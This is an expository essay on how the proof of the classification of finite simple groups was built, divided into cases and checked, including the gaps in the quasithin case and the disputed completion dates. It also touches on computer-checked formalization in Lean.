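# How the classification of finite simple groups was checked, and what that means for long AI-written proofs

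## The theorem and the proof that had to be checked

The classification of finite simple groups is a theorem in algebra that lists all the basic pieces from which finite groups are built. Mathematicians use a finite group to describe a finite set of symmetries. About a hundred people proved the theorem in several hundred papers, which appeared mostly between 1955 and 2004. Group theorists announced that the proof was complete while a large case was still unproved, found and closed gaps, and began to rewrite the whole argument. Their experience is the longest on record with a proof too big for one person to read. In October 2026, the company Axiom Math released a version of the proof that a computer had checked in full.

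### Groups and their simple pieces

A group is a set with an operation that combines any two members into a member of the same set. The operation must be associative, one member, called the identity, must leave every member it is combined with unchanged, and every member must have an inverse that undoes it. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) illustrates this with a cube. Any of the six faces can end up on top, in any of four orientations, so 24 rotations leave the cube looking as it did before. One rotation followed by another is also one of the 24.

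A subgroup is a smaller group inside a group, such as the cube's four rotations about its vertical axis, including the identity, which does nothing. An involution is a member, other than the identity, that gives the identity when performed twice. The cube has nine, all half-turns: three about axes through opposite faces and six about axes through opposite edges. The centralizer of a member is the subgroup of everything that commutes with it, meaning that the two moves give the same result in either order. A rotation commutes with the half-turn about the vertical axis exactly when it keeps that axis vertical, possibly upside down, and 8 of the 24 rotations do, so they form the half-turn's centralizer.

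Defining a simple group also requires the idea of a normal subgroup. A subgroup N of a group G is normal if gNg⁻¹ = N for every g in G. This means that undoing g, applying a member of N, and then redoing g always gives a member of N. The three half-turns about the cube's face axes, together with the identity, form a normal subgroup, because every rotation of the cube moves each face axis onto a face axis. The four rotations about the vertical axis do not, because tipping the cube onto its side makes that axis horizontal. Whenever N is normal, G can be broken down into N and a quotient group G/N, which treats elements of G as the same if they differ only by a member of N. When N is the cube's half-turn subgroup, it has 4 members and the quotient has 6, one for each way of permuting the three face axes.

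A group with more than one member is simple if its only normal subgroups are itself and the identity alone. So the cube's group is not simple. The smallest simple group whose members do not all commute is A₅, the alternating group on five symbols. It consists of the 60 rearrangements that an even number of swaps can produce. A typical involution in A₅ swaps 1 with 2 and 3 with 4, and its centralizer has four members.

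Simple groups are called building blocks because of the Jordan–Hölder theorem, which Solomon (2018) sets out in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups*. Every finite group has a chain of subgroups, from the identity up to the whole group, in which each subgroup is normal in the next and each successive quotient is simple. Any two such chains for a group give the same simple quotients, perhaps in a different order. The cube's group has a chain of subgroups with 1, 2, 4, 12 and 24 members, so its simple quotients have 2, 2, 3 and 2 members, much as 24 factors into primes.

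Multiplying a given set of primes always gives the same number, but the same simple pieces can form different groups. Solomon notes that there are billions of groups with 2¹⁰ = 1,024 members, all with the same ten pieces. The classification does not address how pieces combine. It is useful because group theorists can often reduce a question about all finite groups to one about simple groups and then work through the list. Aschbacher (1979) gave the example of Otto Schreier's conjecture about the symmetries of simple groups, which was then more than half a century old. Such an argument requires a complete list, since a missing group might be an exception.

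### What the theorem states

The exact statement is that every finite simple group is isomorphic to (the same as, after renaming its members) one of the following:

1. a cyclic group of prime order;
2. an alternating group on at least five symbols;
3. a simple group of Lie type;
4. one of 26 sporadic groups.

A cyclic group of prime order is the group of rotations of a regular polygon with a prime number of sides or, for the prime 2, a group with two members. Most finite simple groups are of Lie type. The standard example is PSL(n, q), which consists of n × n matrices of determinant 1 with entries from a finite number system of q elements, where two matrices count as the same if one is a scalar multiple of the other. Axiom counts sixteen infinite families of Lie type. The sporadic groups belong to no infinite family. The smallest has 7,920 members, and the largest, the Monster, has about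 8 × 10⁵³.

Other sources count the same groups slightly differently. Groupprops' *Classification of finite simple groups* counts eighteen infinite families because it includes the cyclic and alternating groups. Wikipedia's *Classification of finite simple groups* mentions a 27th sporadic group because some authors classify the Tits group, a borderline group of Lie type, as sporadic.

Finding the groups was hard, but proving that there are no others was much harder. To put a group on the list, mathematicians construct it and verify that it is simple. *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean* (Höhn, 2026) does this with computer-checked proofs for eight infinite families and fifteen sporadic groups, but explicitly leaves out the proof that the list is complete. That proof has to show that any finite simple group, including one nobody has constructed, is isomorphic to a group already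 on the list.

Daniel Gorenstein, who organized much of the work, lectured on its progress at the 1978 International Congress of Mathematicians. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups* (Gorenstein, 1978) already lists 26 sporadic groups, including two, the Monster and Janko's fourth group, that nobody yet knew existed. So mathematicians had the right answer in 1978, but the proof was perhaps 80% written by Gorenstein's estimate and would take another quarter of a century to complete.

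### The smallest counterexample

The proof works by contradiction. It assumes that some finite simple group is missing from the list and takes G to be a smallest missing group. Every subgroup of G other than G itself has fewer members than G, so its simple pieces are also smaller than G and must be known groups on the list. *The Classification of the Finite Simple Groups* (Testa, 2026) describes the task as deducing that G itself is known.

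The proof identifies G from the centralizer of an involution. If all members of G commute, G is cyclic of prime order and already on the list, so suppose they do not. Walter Feit and John Thompson proved in 1963 that such a simple group has an even number of members, so G contains an involution t. The centralizer of t cannot be all of G, because then t and the identity would form a normal subgroup. It is therefore a proper subgroup made of known pieces. The next step, usually a very long one, is to show that this centralizer closely resembles the centralizer of an involution in some group G* on the list. A recognition theorem must then show that only G* can have such a centralizer, which means that G is G* and so is on the list. In the smallest case, a finite simple group in which some involution has a centralizer of exactly four members must be A₅.

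The proof is long because a simple group might resemble any of many known groups. Gorenstein described one theorem, about simple groups in which certain subgroups are small, that allows about 30 different internal structures, 19 of which each occur in only one group. The argument has to cover every one of these structures, and the opening case, groups with an odd number of members, takes 250 pages by itself.

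This design makes the parts of the proof depend on one another. Gorenstein warned that if somebody found a new simple group late in the project, group theorists would have to consider it as a possible piece of the centralizers in other cases. The reasoning could also become circular. Many convenient facts about finite groups have proofs that use the classification, so nobody may cite those facts while proving it. Solomon describes one such fact that would have helped with an unfinished part of the rewritten proof but could not be used. A checker therefore has to ask how a cited result was proved as well as whether it is true.

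### How long the proof is

The proof is usually put at 10,000 to 15,000 pages, in about 500 papers by about 100 authors, but these figures are rough. In 1978, Gorenstein forecast at least 5,000 journal pages. In December 1985, *The Enormous Theorem* in Scientific American gave 15,000, and Axiom still used roughly that number in 2026. The last large case appeared in print only in 2004, so the 1985 figure cannot be a page count of the finished proof and is better read as an order of magnitude.

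Much of the disagreement seems to be about what counts as part of the proof. An encyclopedia article, *Mathematicians Complete the Classification of All Finite Simple Groups*, gives two figures, over 15,000 pages for a literature of more than 500 papers and over 5,000 pages for the proof "in final form". Research papers contain results that the classification does not need, and later papers replace earlier ones. Some parts of the proof were also published late or not at all. Aschbacher's *Classification of the Finite Simple Groups* dated the completion to the summer of 1980 and added that at least a thousand pages had not yet been published. In 2004, Aschbacher wrote that proofs of some "well-known" results were missing from the literature; the University of St Andrews' *Classification of the Finite Simple Groups* reproduces the passage. The computer-checked version also has more than one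 count. The online map by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, gives a total of 715 papers and books, and its view of the sources that supply statements shows 139.

### What a checker looks for

Hales's *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. This takes so many steps that a computer generally does the checking. The software, called a proof assistant, combines a language for writing definitions, statements and proofs with a program that checks them. Lean, which Leo de Moura introduced in 2013, is the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians. Its kernel is a small program that accepts or rejects each proof. As long as the kernel is sound, faults in the tools that help people or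 AI systems write proofs cannot let a bad proof through. Lean does allow a placeholder, "sorry", for an unproved step, so Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* specifies that its 2026 proof contains no placeholders and relies only on Lean's three standard axioms. The kernel's verdict applies to the formal statement exactly as written. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) shows a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that is false because it allows all the numbers to be zero. Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement, but no proof of it could pass the kernel.

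Gorenstein thought it "humanly impossible to avoid local errors in very long papers" and had no doubt that the 4,000 pages written by then contained many. Some errors are much more serious than others, so it helps to sort them into four kinds.

- A slip is a wrong symbol, reference, constant or table entry that leaves the argument intact once someone corrects it. The errata that Capdeboscq, Gorenstein and colleagues, in *Errata for The Classification of the Finite Simple Groups*, keep for the rewritten proof begin with a wrong bibliographic reference.
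- A missing hypothesis is a condition that a result needs and its statement omits. "PSL(2, q) is simple" is an example, since it holds only for q of at least 4. Castillo-Ramirez (2026), in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, counts missing hypotheses among the small mistakes. That is usually fair, but somebody has to go through every later use of the result and confirm that the condition holds there.
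- A false lemma is an intermediate claim that has counterexamples and that no harmless extra condition can rescue, so the argument needs another route. Cook (2026), in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*, describes one: the 1986 proof of a key theorem in the classification depended on an assertion to which Axiom found counterexamples.
- A missing case is a possibility that the division into cases overlooks, or one that somebody promised to treat and never did. Reading the written pages line by line may not reveal it, since every one of them can be correct. The gap that held up the classification until 2004, in the case of quasithin groups, was of this kind.

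A gap is a step or case that the proof needs but that no written argument establishes, whether or not the conclusion is true. The theorem that Cook describes was true all along, although its 1986 proof did not establish it. The classification as a whole was also true before its proof was complete. In 2004 Aschbacher wrote that group theorists had found gaps in it over the previous twenty years, closed most of them quickly, and struggled with one. None of the repairs added a group to the list. Decades without a new simple group are decent evidence that the theorem is true, but hardly any evidence that a particular lemma in a particular typescript holds. Likewise, a broken lemma is only weak evidence against the theorem. Anyone judging a long proof therefore has to assess the truth of the result and the state of the argument separately, and most of the dates below concern the argument.

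### Timeline

- 1954: Richard Brauer proposes identifying simple groups through the centralizers of their involutions.
- 1963: Feit and Thompson publish their proof, 255 pages long, that every simple group whose members do not all commute has an even number of members.
- 1972: Gorenstein presents a 16-step plan for completing the classification.
- 1980: Group theorists regard the classification as complete, with part of the proof still unpublished.
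- 1982: Gorenstein, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon begin to rewrite the proof in a single series of books.
- 1989: Group theorists notice that the unpublished quasithin manuscript leaves some subcases untreated.
- 2004: Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith publish a proof of the quasithin case.
- October 26, 2026: Axiom releases a computer-checked proof of the whole classification in Lean.

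## How the proof was divided and each part was checked

Brauer's 1954 proposal divided the question about all simple groups into many smaller problems. Each was to find the simple groups that have a given finite group H as the centralizer of an involution, where H contains an involution that commutes with all of H. *Big mathematics*, Remmert and Waldecker's history of the project, recounts that Brauer and K. A. Fowler proved in 1955 that there are only finitely many such simple groups for each H. So one person could take on one H. Working through a case could also add a new group to the list. In 1965, Zvonimir Janko's work on a centralizer with 120 members, made from A₅ and one extra involution, led him to a previously unknown sporadic group with 175,560 members.

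*On Finite Simple Groups and Their Classification* (Solomon, 1995) describes two stages. Until about 1965, Brauer and others learned how to determine a simple group G from a given centralizer H. Over the next decade, group theorists worked to limit what H could be. A centralizer could contain very complicated normal subgroups with an odd number of elements. In the known simple groups, these subgroups are always cyclic and commute with nearly everything, but group theorists had to prove that the same was true in an unknown simple group.

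They eliminated the unwanted odd subgroups by first combining them. The Signalizer Functor Theorem, which grew out of ideas of Thompson and Gorenstein, gives conditions under which the unwanted subgroups from several centralizers fit together into one subgroup, Θ. If Θ is normal in G, then it contains only the identity, because G is simple, and so the unwanted subgroups are trivial too. If Θ is not normal, then the members g of G with gΘg⁻¹ = Θ form a strongly embedded subgroup M, which means that M has an even number of members but shares only an odd number of them with gMg⁻¹ whenever g lies outside M. Helmut Bender had determined all simple groups with a strongly embedded subgroup, and none of them has one that arises in this way, so Θ has to be trivial. The resulting theorem about centralizers takes up the longest chapter of the classification, according to Solomon, and its proof depends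 on results by different people fitting together exactly.

### Gorenstein's sixteen steps

By 1972 group theorists had strong methods and many finished cases, but no overall plan for the rest. Gorenstein presented a 16-step plan in Chicago that June. He split the possibilities for a smallest missing group into several layers of cases. For each part he explained whether it was covered by existing papers or wide open, whether he had an idea for it, and where he expected trouble.

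Solomon recalls that no leading group theorist except Gorenstein believed in 1972 that they would finish the classification that century. Remmert and Waldecker's interviewees remembered the plan as good but completely unrealistic. Several important points in it were out of date within months. By 1976, mainly because of a run of results by Aschbacher, almost everyone thought the problem was as good as solved. At a conference in Duluth that year, Aschbacher, Gorenstein and Lyons, Gilman and Griess, and Mason had laid claim to all the remaining major pieces.

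In 1976, Timmesfeld announced a breakthrough on a problem whose hypothesis holds for 16 of the 26 sporadic groups. Group theorists took this as a sign that they had found nearly all the sporadic groups, even though Smith, Stroth and others still had to prove major cases of the problem.

Gorenstein assigned tasks and tracked progress, and colleagues called him the project's CEO. When a plan changes as people carry it out, somebody has to keep the list of open cases up to date, and here that seems to have been mostly Gorenstein. Remmert and Waldecker are still looking for sources that show exactly how he and others divided the work, which matters to anyone who wants to check the division afterwards. They nevertheless find it hard to imagine how group theorists could have felt certain that they had finished without a plan for dividing the work, since only a systematic division into cases can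 be relied on to catch an unknown group.

### The case tree

Describing the cases requires three definitions. The 2-rank of a group is the largest number of independent involutions that all commute. For example, A₅ has 2-rank 2. The p-rank is the same count for elements of prime order p. A component of a subgroup is a simple group whose elements do not all commute, possibly enlarged by elements that commute with all of it. It must be normal in the subgroup or connected to it by a chain of subgroups, each normal in the next.

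The largest division in the proof depends on whether centralizers of involutions have components. In the group of invertible 5 × 5 matrices with entries from a number system of q elements, where q is odd and greater than 3, the diagonal matrix with entries −1, −1, 1, 1, 1 is an involution. The matrices that commute with it are exactly those that split into a 2 × 2 block and a 3 × 3 block, so its centralizer is made of two smaller matrix groups, each of which contains a component. If q is a power of 2, then −1 equals 1 and this diagonal matrix is the identity. Involutions then look like the 2 × 2 matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), whose square is the identity because 1 + 1 = 0. Their centralizers have a large normal subgroup whose size is a power of 2, and they have no components.

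For an unknown simple group G whose members do not all commute, the cases are as follows. This is Solomon's outline, slightly simplified.

1. Odd order: G has an odd number of members. Feit and Thompson proved that there are no such groups.
2. 2-rank 2: Alperin, Brauer, Gorenstein, Walter and Lyons found all of these. Earlier theorems rule out 2-rank 1.
3. Odd type: G has 2-rank at least 3, and the centralizer of some involution has a component. A theorem of Aschbacher makes it possible to choose the involution so that, roughly, one component K fills almost all of its centralizer. K is smaller than G and so is already on the list. For each K on the list, somebody then has to find every G that fits.
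4. Characteristic 2 type, quasithin: no involution has a component in its centralizer, and a number called e(G) is at most 2. To compute e(G), take each subgroup P of G with 2, 4, 8 or some higher power of 2 members, form the subgroup of all g with gPg⁻¹ = P, and find the largest p-rank that any of these subgroups has for an odd prime p.
5. Characteristic 2 type, generic: e(G) is at least 3, and the centralizer of some element of a suitable odd prime order has a component. The method for odd type then works with that element in place of the involution.
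6. Characteristic 2 type, Klinger–Mason: e(G) is at least 3, but there are no components to work with, either for involutions or for those elements of odd order.

Most simple groups turn up in generic cases, where general methods handle much of the proof. The small cases need longer and more delicate arguments. Solomon explains that the signalizer method breaks down in them, and that the theorems used there to identify a group require very detailed information about its internal structure. In the plan for the second-generation proof, all 26 sporadic groups appear outside the generic part. So any missing group would most likely be in one of these harder cases.

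This division creates two duties. Every case must end in a finished proof, and each paper must prove exactly what the next one assumes.

Jean-Pierre Serre, a French mathematician who followed the classification sceptically from outside, described a small example of a forgotten case in a 2003 interview in Norsk Matematisk Forening's *INFOMAT*. He had received a computer-made list of about 20 subgroups of a certain group, and easily found about 30 by hand. The people who made the list had done part of the computation in Japan and part in Germany, and had forgotten a part in between. If somebody forgets a case of the classification, the remaining pages prove only that every finite simple group is on the classification's list or belongs to the forgotten case. Until 2004, group theorists had a complete proof of only this kind of weaker theorem, because the proof for the quasithin groups was incomplete.

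Solomon's outline also shows how someone could fail at the second duty. He states a theorem behind the division between odd type and characteristic 2 type, then notes that the signalizer method proves a slightly weaker version, which is all that later papers can use. He also mentions a fact about strongly embedded subgroups for odd primes whose general proof uses the finished classification. Using that fact to prove the classification would be circular, so the classification relies on a special case that Aschbacher proved.

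*Whither Mathematics?* (Davies 2004) describes more ordinary versions of the same problem in analysis, Davies's own field. A theorem often exists in many versions with similar conclusions but different technical conditions. Books may also state a condition once, at the start of a chapter, far from the theorem that needs it. Two referees who each read one paper carefully can both miss a mismatch in conditions between the papers, because neither is asked to compare them.

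### The odd order paper and its readers

Feit and Thompson's paper was the first very long argument in the classification and has had more scrutiny than most of what followed. It fills pages 775 to 1029 of the 1963 volume of the Pacific Journal of Mathematics, according to the bibliography of Solomon's *A brief history of the classification of the finite simple groups* (2001). In 1960, Feit and Thompson had published a 17-page paper with Marshall Hall about groups in which the centralizer of every non-identity element satisfies a strong condition close to commutativity.

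Other experts heard parts of the argument well before it appeared in print. Thompson lectured on an early stage of it at a workshop in Oberwolfach, Germany, in 1960, and one participant, Gerhard Pazderski, still remembers the lectures vividly. Feit and Thompson then took part in a special year on group theory in Chicago in 1960–61 with Brauer, Suzuki, Higman, Alperin and Gorenstein. Remmert and Waldecker do not report who refereed the paper or how. The better evidence that the proof is correct comes from people who read it later.

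Claude Chevalley made the proof the topic of a seminar, intending to give a complete account, and gave up after two years. Serre tells this story in *Interview with Jean-Pierre Serre* (Chong and Leong, 1985) as an example of theorems that are very useful but too long to check without spending a sizable part of one's life on them. He thought that people who needed such a theorem probably had to accept it on faith, and he was not comfortable with that. The failed seminar shows how much work a complete reading took, even for a very strong mathematician with a seminar to help him, but it isn't evidence of a mistake in the paper.

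Specialists had a reason to make that effort, because they needed the methods. Solomon writes that understanding the paper became almost indispensable for anyone who wanted to keep working on the classification. Gorenstein's 1968 textbook served as a reader's guide. Bender began reworking the proof in the late 1960s, and books by Bender and Glauberman and by Peterfalvi later gave new versions of its two main parts. Eventually a proof assistant checked the theorem as well. Few other papers in the classification had nearly as many independent readings before 2026.

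### Referees, seminars and preprints

Referees usually check less than outsiders imagine. D'Alessandro collects the evidence in *Transferable and Fixable Proofs*. The number theorist Melvyn Nathanson wrote in 2008 that many referees read the introduction and the statements of the results, glance at the proofs, and recommend publication if everything seems fine. In a 2010 survey, journal editors rated judging novelty as a more important task for referees than checking correctness. About half said referees should check some of the arguments in detail, but not necessarily all.

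Line Andersen interviewed seven mathematicians about how they referee. They first compare the outline of a proof with what they already know. Then they ask whether each intermediate result is plausible and whether the methods used could plausibly prove it. They usually read line by line only where something looks surprising or suspicious. Andersen concluded that published proofs often contain minor errors but rarely ones that nobody can repair.

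These studies were done decades after most of the classification, and they cover mathematics in general. But I see no reason to think that referees of 200-page papers in the 1970s were much more thorough.

Plausibility checks of this kind are good at catching claims that look wrong. They are worse at catching false lemmas that look right, and worse still at catching cases missing from the proof.

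Asking referees to check everything also has problems. When Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture about packing spheres in 1998, the Annals of Mathematics assembled about twenty leading experts to referee it, who began with a conference to decide their strategy. Davies reports that referees gradually left the team over the years, and that the effort had to stop in early 2004. Hales's proof was of a single result, although it included heavy computer calculations, while the classification consists of several hundred papers.

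For a while, seminars made up for some of this. According to Solomon, individuals and seminar groups always made serious efforts to read and digest most of the papers that appeared between 1960 and 1975. Checking was weakest as the project approached its announced end. At least 3,000 pages of dense preprints arrived between 1976 and 1980, and the community could not absorb them. Geoffrey Mason's 800-page typescript on quasithin groups is the best-known example, but Solomon describes it as an extreme case among other manuscripts from those years that nobody had fully digested.

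Experts also checked results by using them. Somebody who applies a lemma in a new setting may notice that it gives an absurd answer. This check works well for the methods at the root of the case tree, such as the odd order theorem and the signalizer theorems, because many later papers rely on them. It works much less well for a paper that settles a single case, since the rest of the proof may need that paper only once, when somebody combines all the cases. The quasithin typescript was such a paper, and nobody noticed until 1989 that it omitted some subcases.

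The project may also have made little use of a large group of competent, independent readers in the Soviet Union. Remmert and Waldecker found a substantial number of relevant Soviet publications, but hardly any evidence that researchers on either side of the Iron Curtain referred to each other's work. They are still investigating this.

Much of the communication was in person. Remmert and Waldecker think that without the conferences and special years, information would have reached far fewer people and the work would have taken much longer. They note that only Alma Steingart's 2012 study of the collaboration has examined this history systematically so far. They treat trust and consensus as central to it. Mathematicians had in principle checked each paper, but it was difficult or impossible for anyone to understand the whole proof.

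### Trusting a proof that contains errors

Aschbacher (2005), in *Highly complex proofs and implications of such proofs*, starts from the premise that nobody can write out a very long and complicated argument without error, and asks whether such a "proof" is really a proof. The case for confidence in the classification anyway has roughly these steps:

1. An argument of this length certainly contains errors.
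2. The experts know the methods well enough to repair an error once somebody finds it.
3. The errors found so far needed only local repairs, which left the results depending on them standing.
4. So the remaining errors are probably repairable too, and the theorem is probably true.

Hardly anyone disputes the first premise. In the abstract of his 2023 Texas State University talk, *Highlights from the Classification of the Finite Simple Groups*, Solomon still calls the proof completed in 2004 a first draft.

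The second premise is partly right, because experts often do know which theorems they can apply more generally. Davies gives an example from his own teaching. A student challenged him to justify using a classical result, Mercer's theorem, in a more general setting than the original. He looked through half a dozen books, found no version that was general enough, and wrote out a four-page proof. He had been confident throughout that the result was correct, and he was right. But experts gain this kind of knowledge by working through the original proof, and few people had done that for much of the material from 1976 to 1980.

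The third premise concerns the record of repairs, which is fairly good. Group theorists quickly closed most of the gaps found by 2004. The exception is the quasithin case, which took Aschbacher and Smith more than 1,200 pages. Their repair was local, in that the other cases still stood, but it was neither small nor easy.

Most of the disagreement is about whether the record of repaired gaps shows that the proof is robust. Davies reports Aschbacher's view that it seems to be, because moderate extra work has filled every gap found so far without affecting the main lines of the proof. Davies replies that a chain is as strong as its weakest link, and replacing the faulty links found so far does not guarantee the others. If the proof is more like a web, where many threads can fail without bringing down the whole, one hole could still be large enough for a fly to get through.

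Even if almost every error in the proof can be repaired, there may still be one that can't. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 500 errors remain and that each independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being beyond repair. Then the chance that at least one is beyond repair is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39%. With a one-in-a-million chance for each error, it falls to about 0.05%. To be confident that all 500 can be repaired, we would need the chance for each error to be far below one in 500, and a few decades of successful repairs cannot establish that by themselves.

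Gorenstein had warned that an overlooked simple group could reopen other cases, so this kind of error would not be local. Aschbacher partly agrees and, according to Davies, admits that somebody might one day discover a new finite simple group. A group much like the known ones might not be too disturbing, but a very different one would reopen the whole problem.

Serre objected to calling the result a theorem. Asked in 1985 whether he believed in the classification, he answered "More or less - and rather more than less", and added that he would be amused by a new sporadic group but did not expect one. In 2003 he said he had argued for years with group theorists who claimed the theorem had been proved. When he asked about the quasithin case, specialists told him that it was not a gap, just something nobody had written up, and that there was an incomplete, unpublished manuscript of 800 pages.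 Serre considered this a gap, and he wanted other experts to check Aschbacher and Smith's new manuscript before anyone celebrated.

These positions are compatible, because the argument from local repair is about whether the list is complete, and Serre was asking whether anyone had written down a proof that it is. He advised mathematicians in other fields to use the theorem but make clear which parts of their proofs depend on it.

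### What no single reader could do

The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, in *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability* (2009), calls a proof transferable if a relevant expert will become convinced of its conclusion just by considering each of its steps. Proofs are normally transferable, so the expert does not have to trust the author or know how the author came up with the steps.

Easwaran's main contrast is with a probabilistic test for prime numbers. To test whether n is prime, it picks random numbers below n and does a quick calculation with each. If n is not prime, each pick has at least a 3/4 chance of showing this, so the chance that 15 picks all fail to show it is less than one in a billion. That is arguably a smaller risk of error than in a 10,000-page proof, yet mathematicians do not accept the test as a proof. Easwaran thinks this is because a reader who sees only the 15 numbers cannot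 tell whether the author chose them at random, and so has to take the author's word for it.

The classification does not fit this standard easily. Easwaran writes that referees had checked all of it but that no one person had been able to follow all of it. The claim about referees overstates what had been checked in the 1980s, when the quasithin typescript was unpublished and some "well-known" results had no proof in print. Easwaran accepts that for exceptionally long proofs every mathematician may have to take some parts on testimony, as long as every part is transferable, so that no particular step requires testimony. The classification failed even this weaker test until Aschbacher and Smith finished their work. Mason's typescript was missing some subcases, so an expert who read every page would still not have had a proof of the quasithin case.

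Joshua Habgood-Coote and Fenner Tanswell, whose analysis draws on Steingart's history, suggest applying the standard to a community, so that a proof is transferable if the relevant experts together would become convinced by considering its steps. D'Alessandro thinks this deals with length but not with mistakes. A hundred people can read a proof that is too long for one person, but if a step is wrong as written, somebody still has to find the error and think of a repair that is not on the page. Dividing the reading also does not automatically check that the papers fit together. Wherever one paper relies on another, somebody has to read the relevant parts of both and compare the exact hypotheses.

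D'Alessandro concludes that mathematicians require something weaker, which he calls corrigibility. A proof is corrigible if experts judge it correct in outline and believe that the community could fix any errors with existing methods. He defends this as a sensible policy. Full checking would further slow down journals, some of which already took a median of more than a year and a half to accept a paper in 2020, and important proofs get more scrutiny later anyway, as people rewrite and adapt them.

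The classification only partly supports that last claim. Mathematicians in many fields used the theorem heavily from about 1980 onward, but they could use the list of groups without reading the proof, so their work did little to test the proof's weak cases. Specialists did the checking, and finding and fixing errors depends on having enough of them. Davies worried in 2004 that within ten years most of the leading figures might have stopped working, and that too few people would understand the proof well enough to finish writing it down.

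## The quasithin case: announced too early, proved in 2004

For more than twenty years after group theorists announced the classification, its quasithin case depended on an unfinished manuscript. This was the largest known gap in the proof, and enough documents survive to establish when most of the events happened.

### Which groups are quasithin

Whether a finite group G is quasithin depends on the number e(G). A 2-subgroup is a subgroup whose number of members is a power of 2. The normalizer N_G(P) of a subgroup P consists of every g in G with gPg⁻¹ = P, and a 2-local subgroup is the normalizer of a 2-subgroup with more than one member. In these terms, e(G) is the largest p-rank, for any odd prime p, that occurs in a 2-local subgroup:

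e(G) = max { m_p(N_G(P)) : p an odd prime, P ≠ 1 a 2-subgroup of G }

Here m_p is the p-rank. G is quasithin if e(G) is at most 2, and thin if e(G) is at most 1.

A₅ is thin. The normalizer of each two-element subgroup has four elements, none of odd prime order. The normalizer of each four-element subgroup has 12 elements, the even rearrangements of four symbols. It contains elements of order 3, but no two independent ones commute, so e(A₅) = 1. But A₅ also has 2-rank 2, so it belongs to a case that group theorists had finished earlier.

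GL(4, 2) lies in the quasithin case. It consists of the invertible 4 × 4 matrices with entries 0 and 1, with arithmetic modulo 2. It has 20,160 members and is isomorphic to A₈. Let P be the set of matrices that, when divided into four 2 × 2 blocks, have the identity in both diagonal blocks, zeros at the lower left and anything at the upper right. P has 16 members, which all commute, and each squares to the identity because 1 + 1 = 0. Its normalizer consists of all the invertible matrices with zeros in the lower left block, and has 6 × 6 × 16 = 576 members. Each diagonal block can contain an element of order 3 independently of the other, so the normalizer has 3-rank 2. No subgroup has a higher p-rank for any odd prime p, because 20,160 = 2⁶ × 3² × 5 × 7 is not divisible by the cube of an odd prime. Therefore e(GL(4, 2)) = 2.

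A 6 × 6 matrix has room for three such blocks, so GL(6, 2) has a 2-local subgroup of 3-rank 3 and is not quasithin. Quasithin groups are small only in this sense and can have arbitrarily many elements. For example, PSL(3, q) is quasithin whenever q is a power of 2.

### Why the general methods stop working

The difficult quasithin groups are those of characteristic 2 type, where no involution has a component in its centralizer. The usual approach is to apply the signalizer method to elements of some odd prime order p, which fits together pieces of the centralizers of commuting elements. Three independent elements give enough overlap for the pieces to fit, but two may not. The main application of the method in Solomon's 1995 outline therefore requires p-rank at least 3, and no 2-local subgroup of a quasithin group has p-rank that high for any odd p.

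That leaves the 2-local subgroups. Let T be a largest 2-subgroup of G. In Solomon's outline, the first step is to find two 2-local subgroups, P₁ and P₂, that both contain T and together generate G. If only one maximal 2-local subgroup contained T, that subgroup would be strongly embedded and Bender's theorem would identify G. The next step is to build a geometry from P₁ and P₂ and identify G by recognizing that geometry.

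GL(3, 2), which has 168 members, is a small example. It acts on the smallest projective plane, which has seven points and seven lines. Let P₁ be the subgroup that fixes a chosen point, and P₂ the subgroup that fixes a chosen line through that point. Each has 24 members, and the eight members they share form T. The group splits into seven translates (cosets) of P₁, one for each point, and also into seven of P₂, one for each line. A translate of P₁ overlaps a translate of P₂ exactly when the corresponding point lies on the corresponding line. So anyone who knows GL(3, 2) and its subgroups P₁ and P₂ can reconstruct the plane.

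According to the quasithin theorem, if G has no strongly embedded subgroup, then it is either a group of Lie type with a two-part geometry of this kind or one of a short list of exceptions. The exceptions include several sporadic groups and GL(4, 2), whose geometry has three parts (points, lines and planes). The prover does not know in advance which P₁ and P₂ will occur, so has to follow every possible pair to a known group or a contradiction.

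The original attempt used the weak closure method, which Thompson introduced and Aschbacher extended. It tracks how the conjugates of a chosen subgroup lie inside the 2-local subgroups. Around 1980 David Goldschmidt introduced the amalgam method, whose rivalry with weak closure mattered a good deal for the manuscript. The amalgam method sets G aside and studies only P₁, P₂ and their intersection, through their action on an infinite tree.

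### Mason's manuscript

Aschbacher published the thin case in 1978 in a 103-page paper. Geoffrey Mason had taken on the rest, where e(G) = 2, and announced in about 1980 that he had classified the quasithin groups of characteristic 2 type. He distributed his typescript of about 800 pages slowly, one section at a time, and only a few people had copies. It never appeared in a journal, and the bibliography of Solomon's 2001 history still lists it as an "unpublished typescript".

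Solomon reports that Mason abandoned his almost complete paper because he considered Goldschmidt's amalgam method superior to his own approach. Goldschmidt, Bernd Stellmacher and Gernot Stroth were producing beautiful papers with the method, and Mason believed it was bound to yield a new proof of the quasithin theorem soon. He later moved to moonshine, the study of unexpected links between the Monster and number theory, and had no interest in returning to the manuscript.

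The new proof did not come soon. In 1995, two of Stellmacher's major papers, including one on thin groups, were still unpublished. Ronan says in *The Classification* that the later work that might have covered the same ground did not fully do so.

In 1989 somebody noticed that the typescript did not treat certain small subcases. Aschbacher treated them in another typescript, which he distributed in 1992. According to Solomon, this filled the gap, although the text needed more editing and nobody had submitted the combined proof for publication.

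The theorem rested on two unpublished typescripts. Aschbacher's began where Mason's ended and assumed everything that Mason said he had proved. Aschbacher had read Mason's manuscript only superficially, but it seemed to him that lemmas were missing even from the part it did cover. He also believed that Mason had seriously addressed the problem and could have turned the manuscript into a proof with enough work. The phrase "certain small subcases" describes what people noticed in 1989 and probably understates what a full proof still required.

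### Finished in 1980, 1981 or 1983?

Accounts of the classification give different dates for its completion. Aschbacher put it in the summer of 1980. Nitsa Movshovitz-Hadar, in an article for mathematics teachers, quotes Gorenstein's 1983 proclamation that the work was completed in February 1981. In a 2018 progress report, Solomon says only that in 1981 the project "appeared to be nearing its conclusion".

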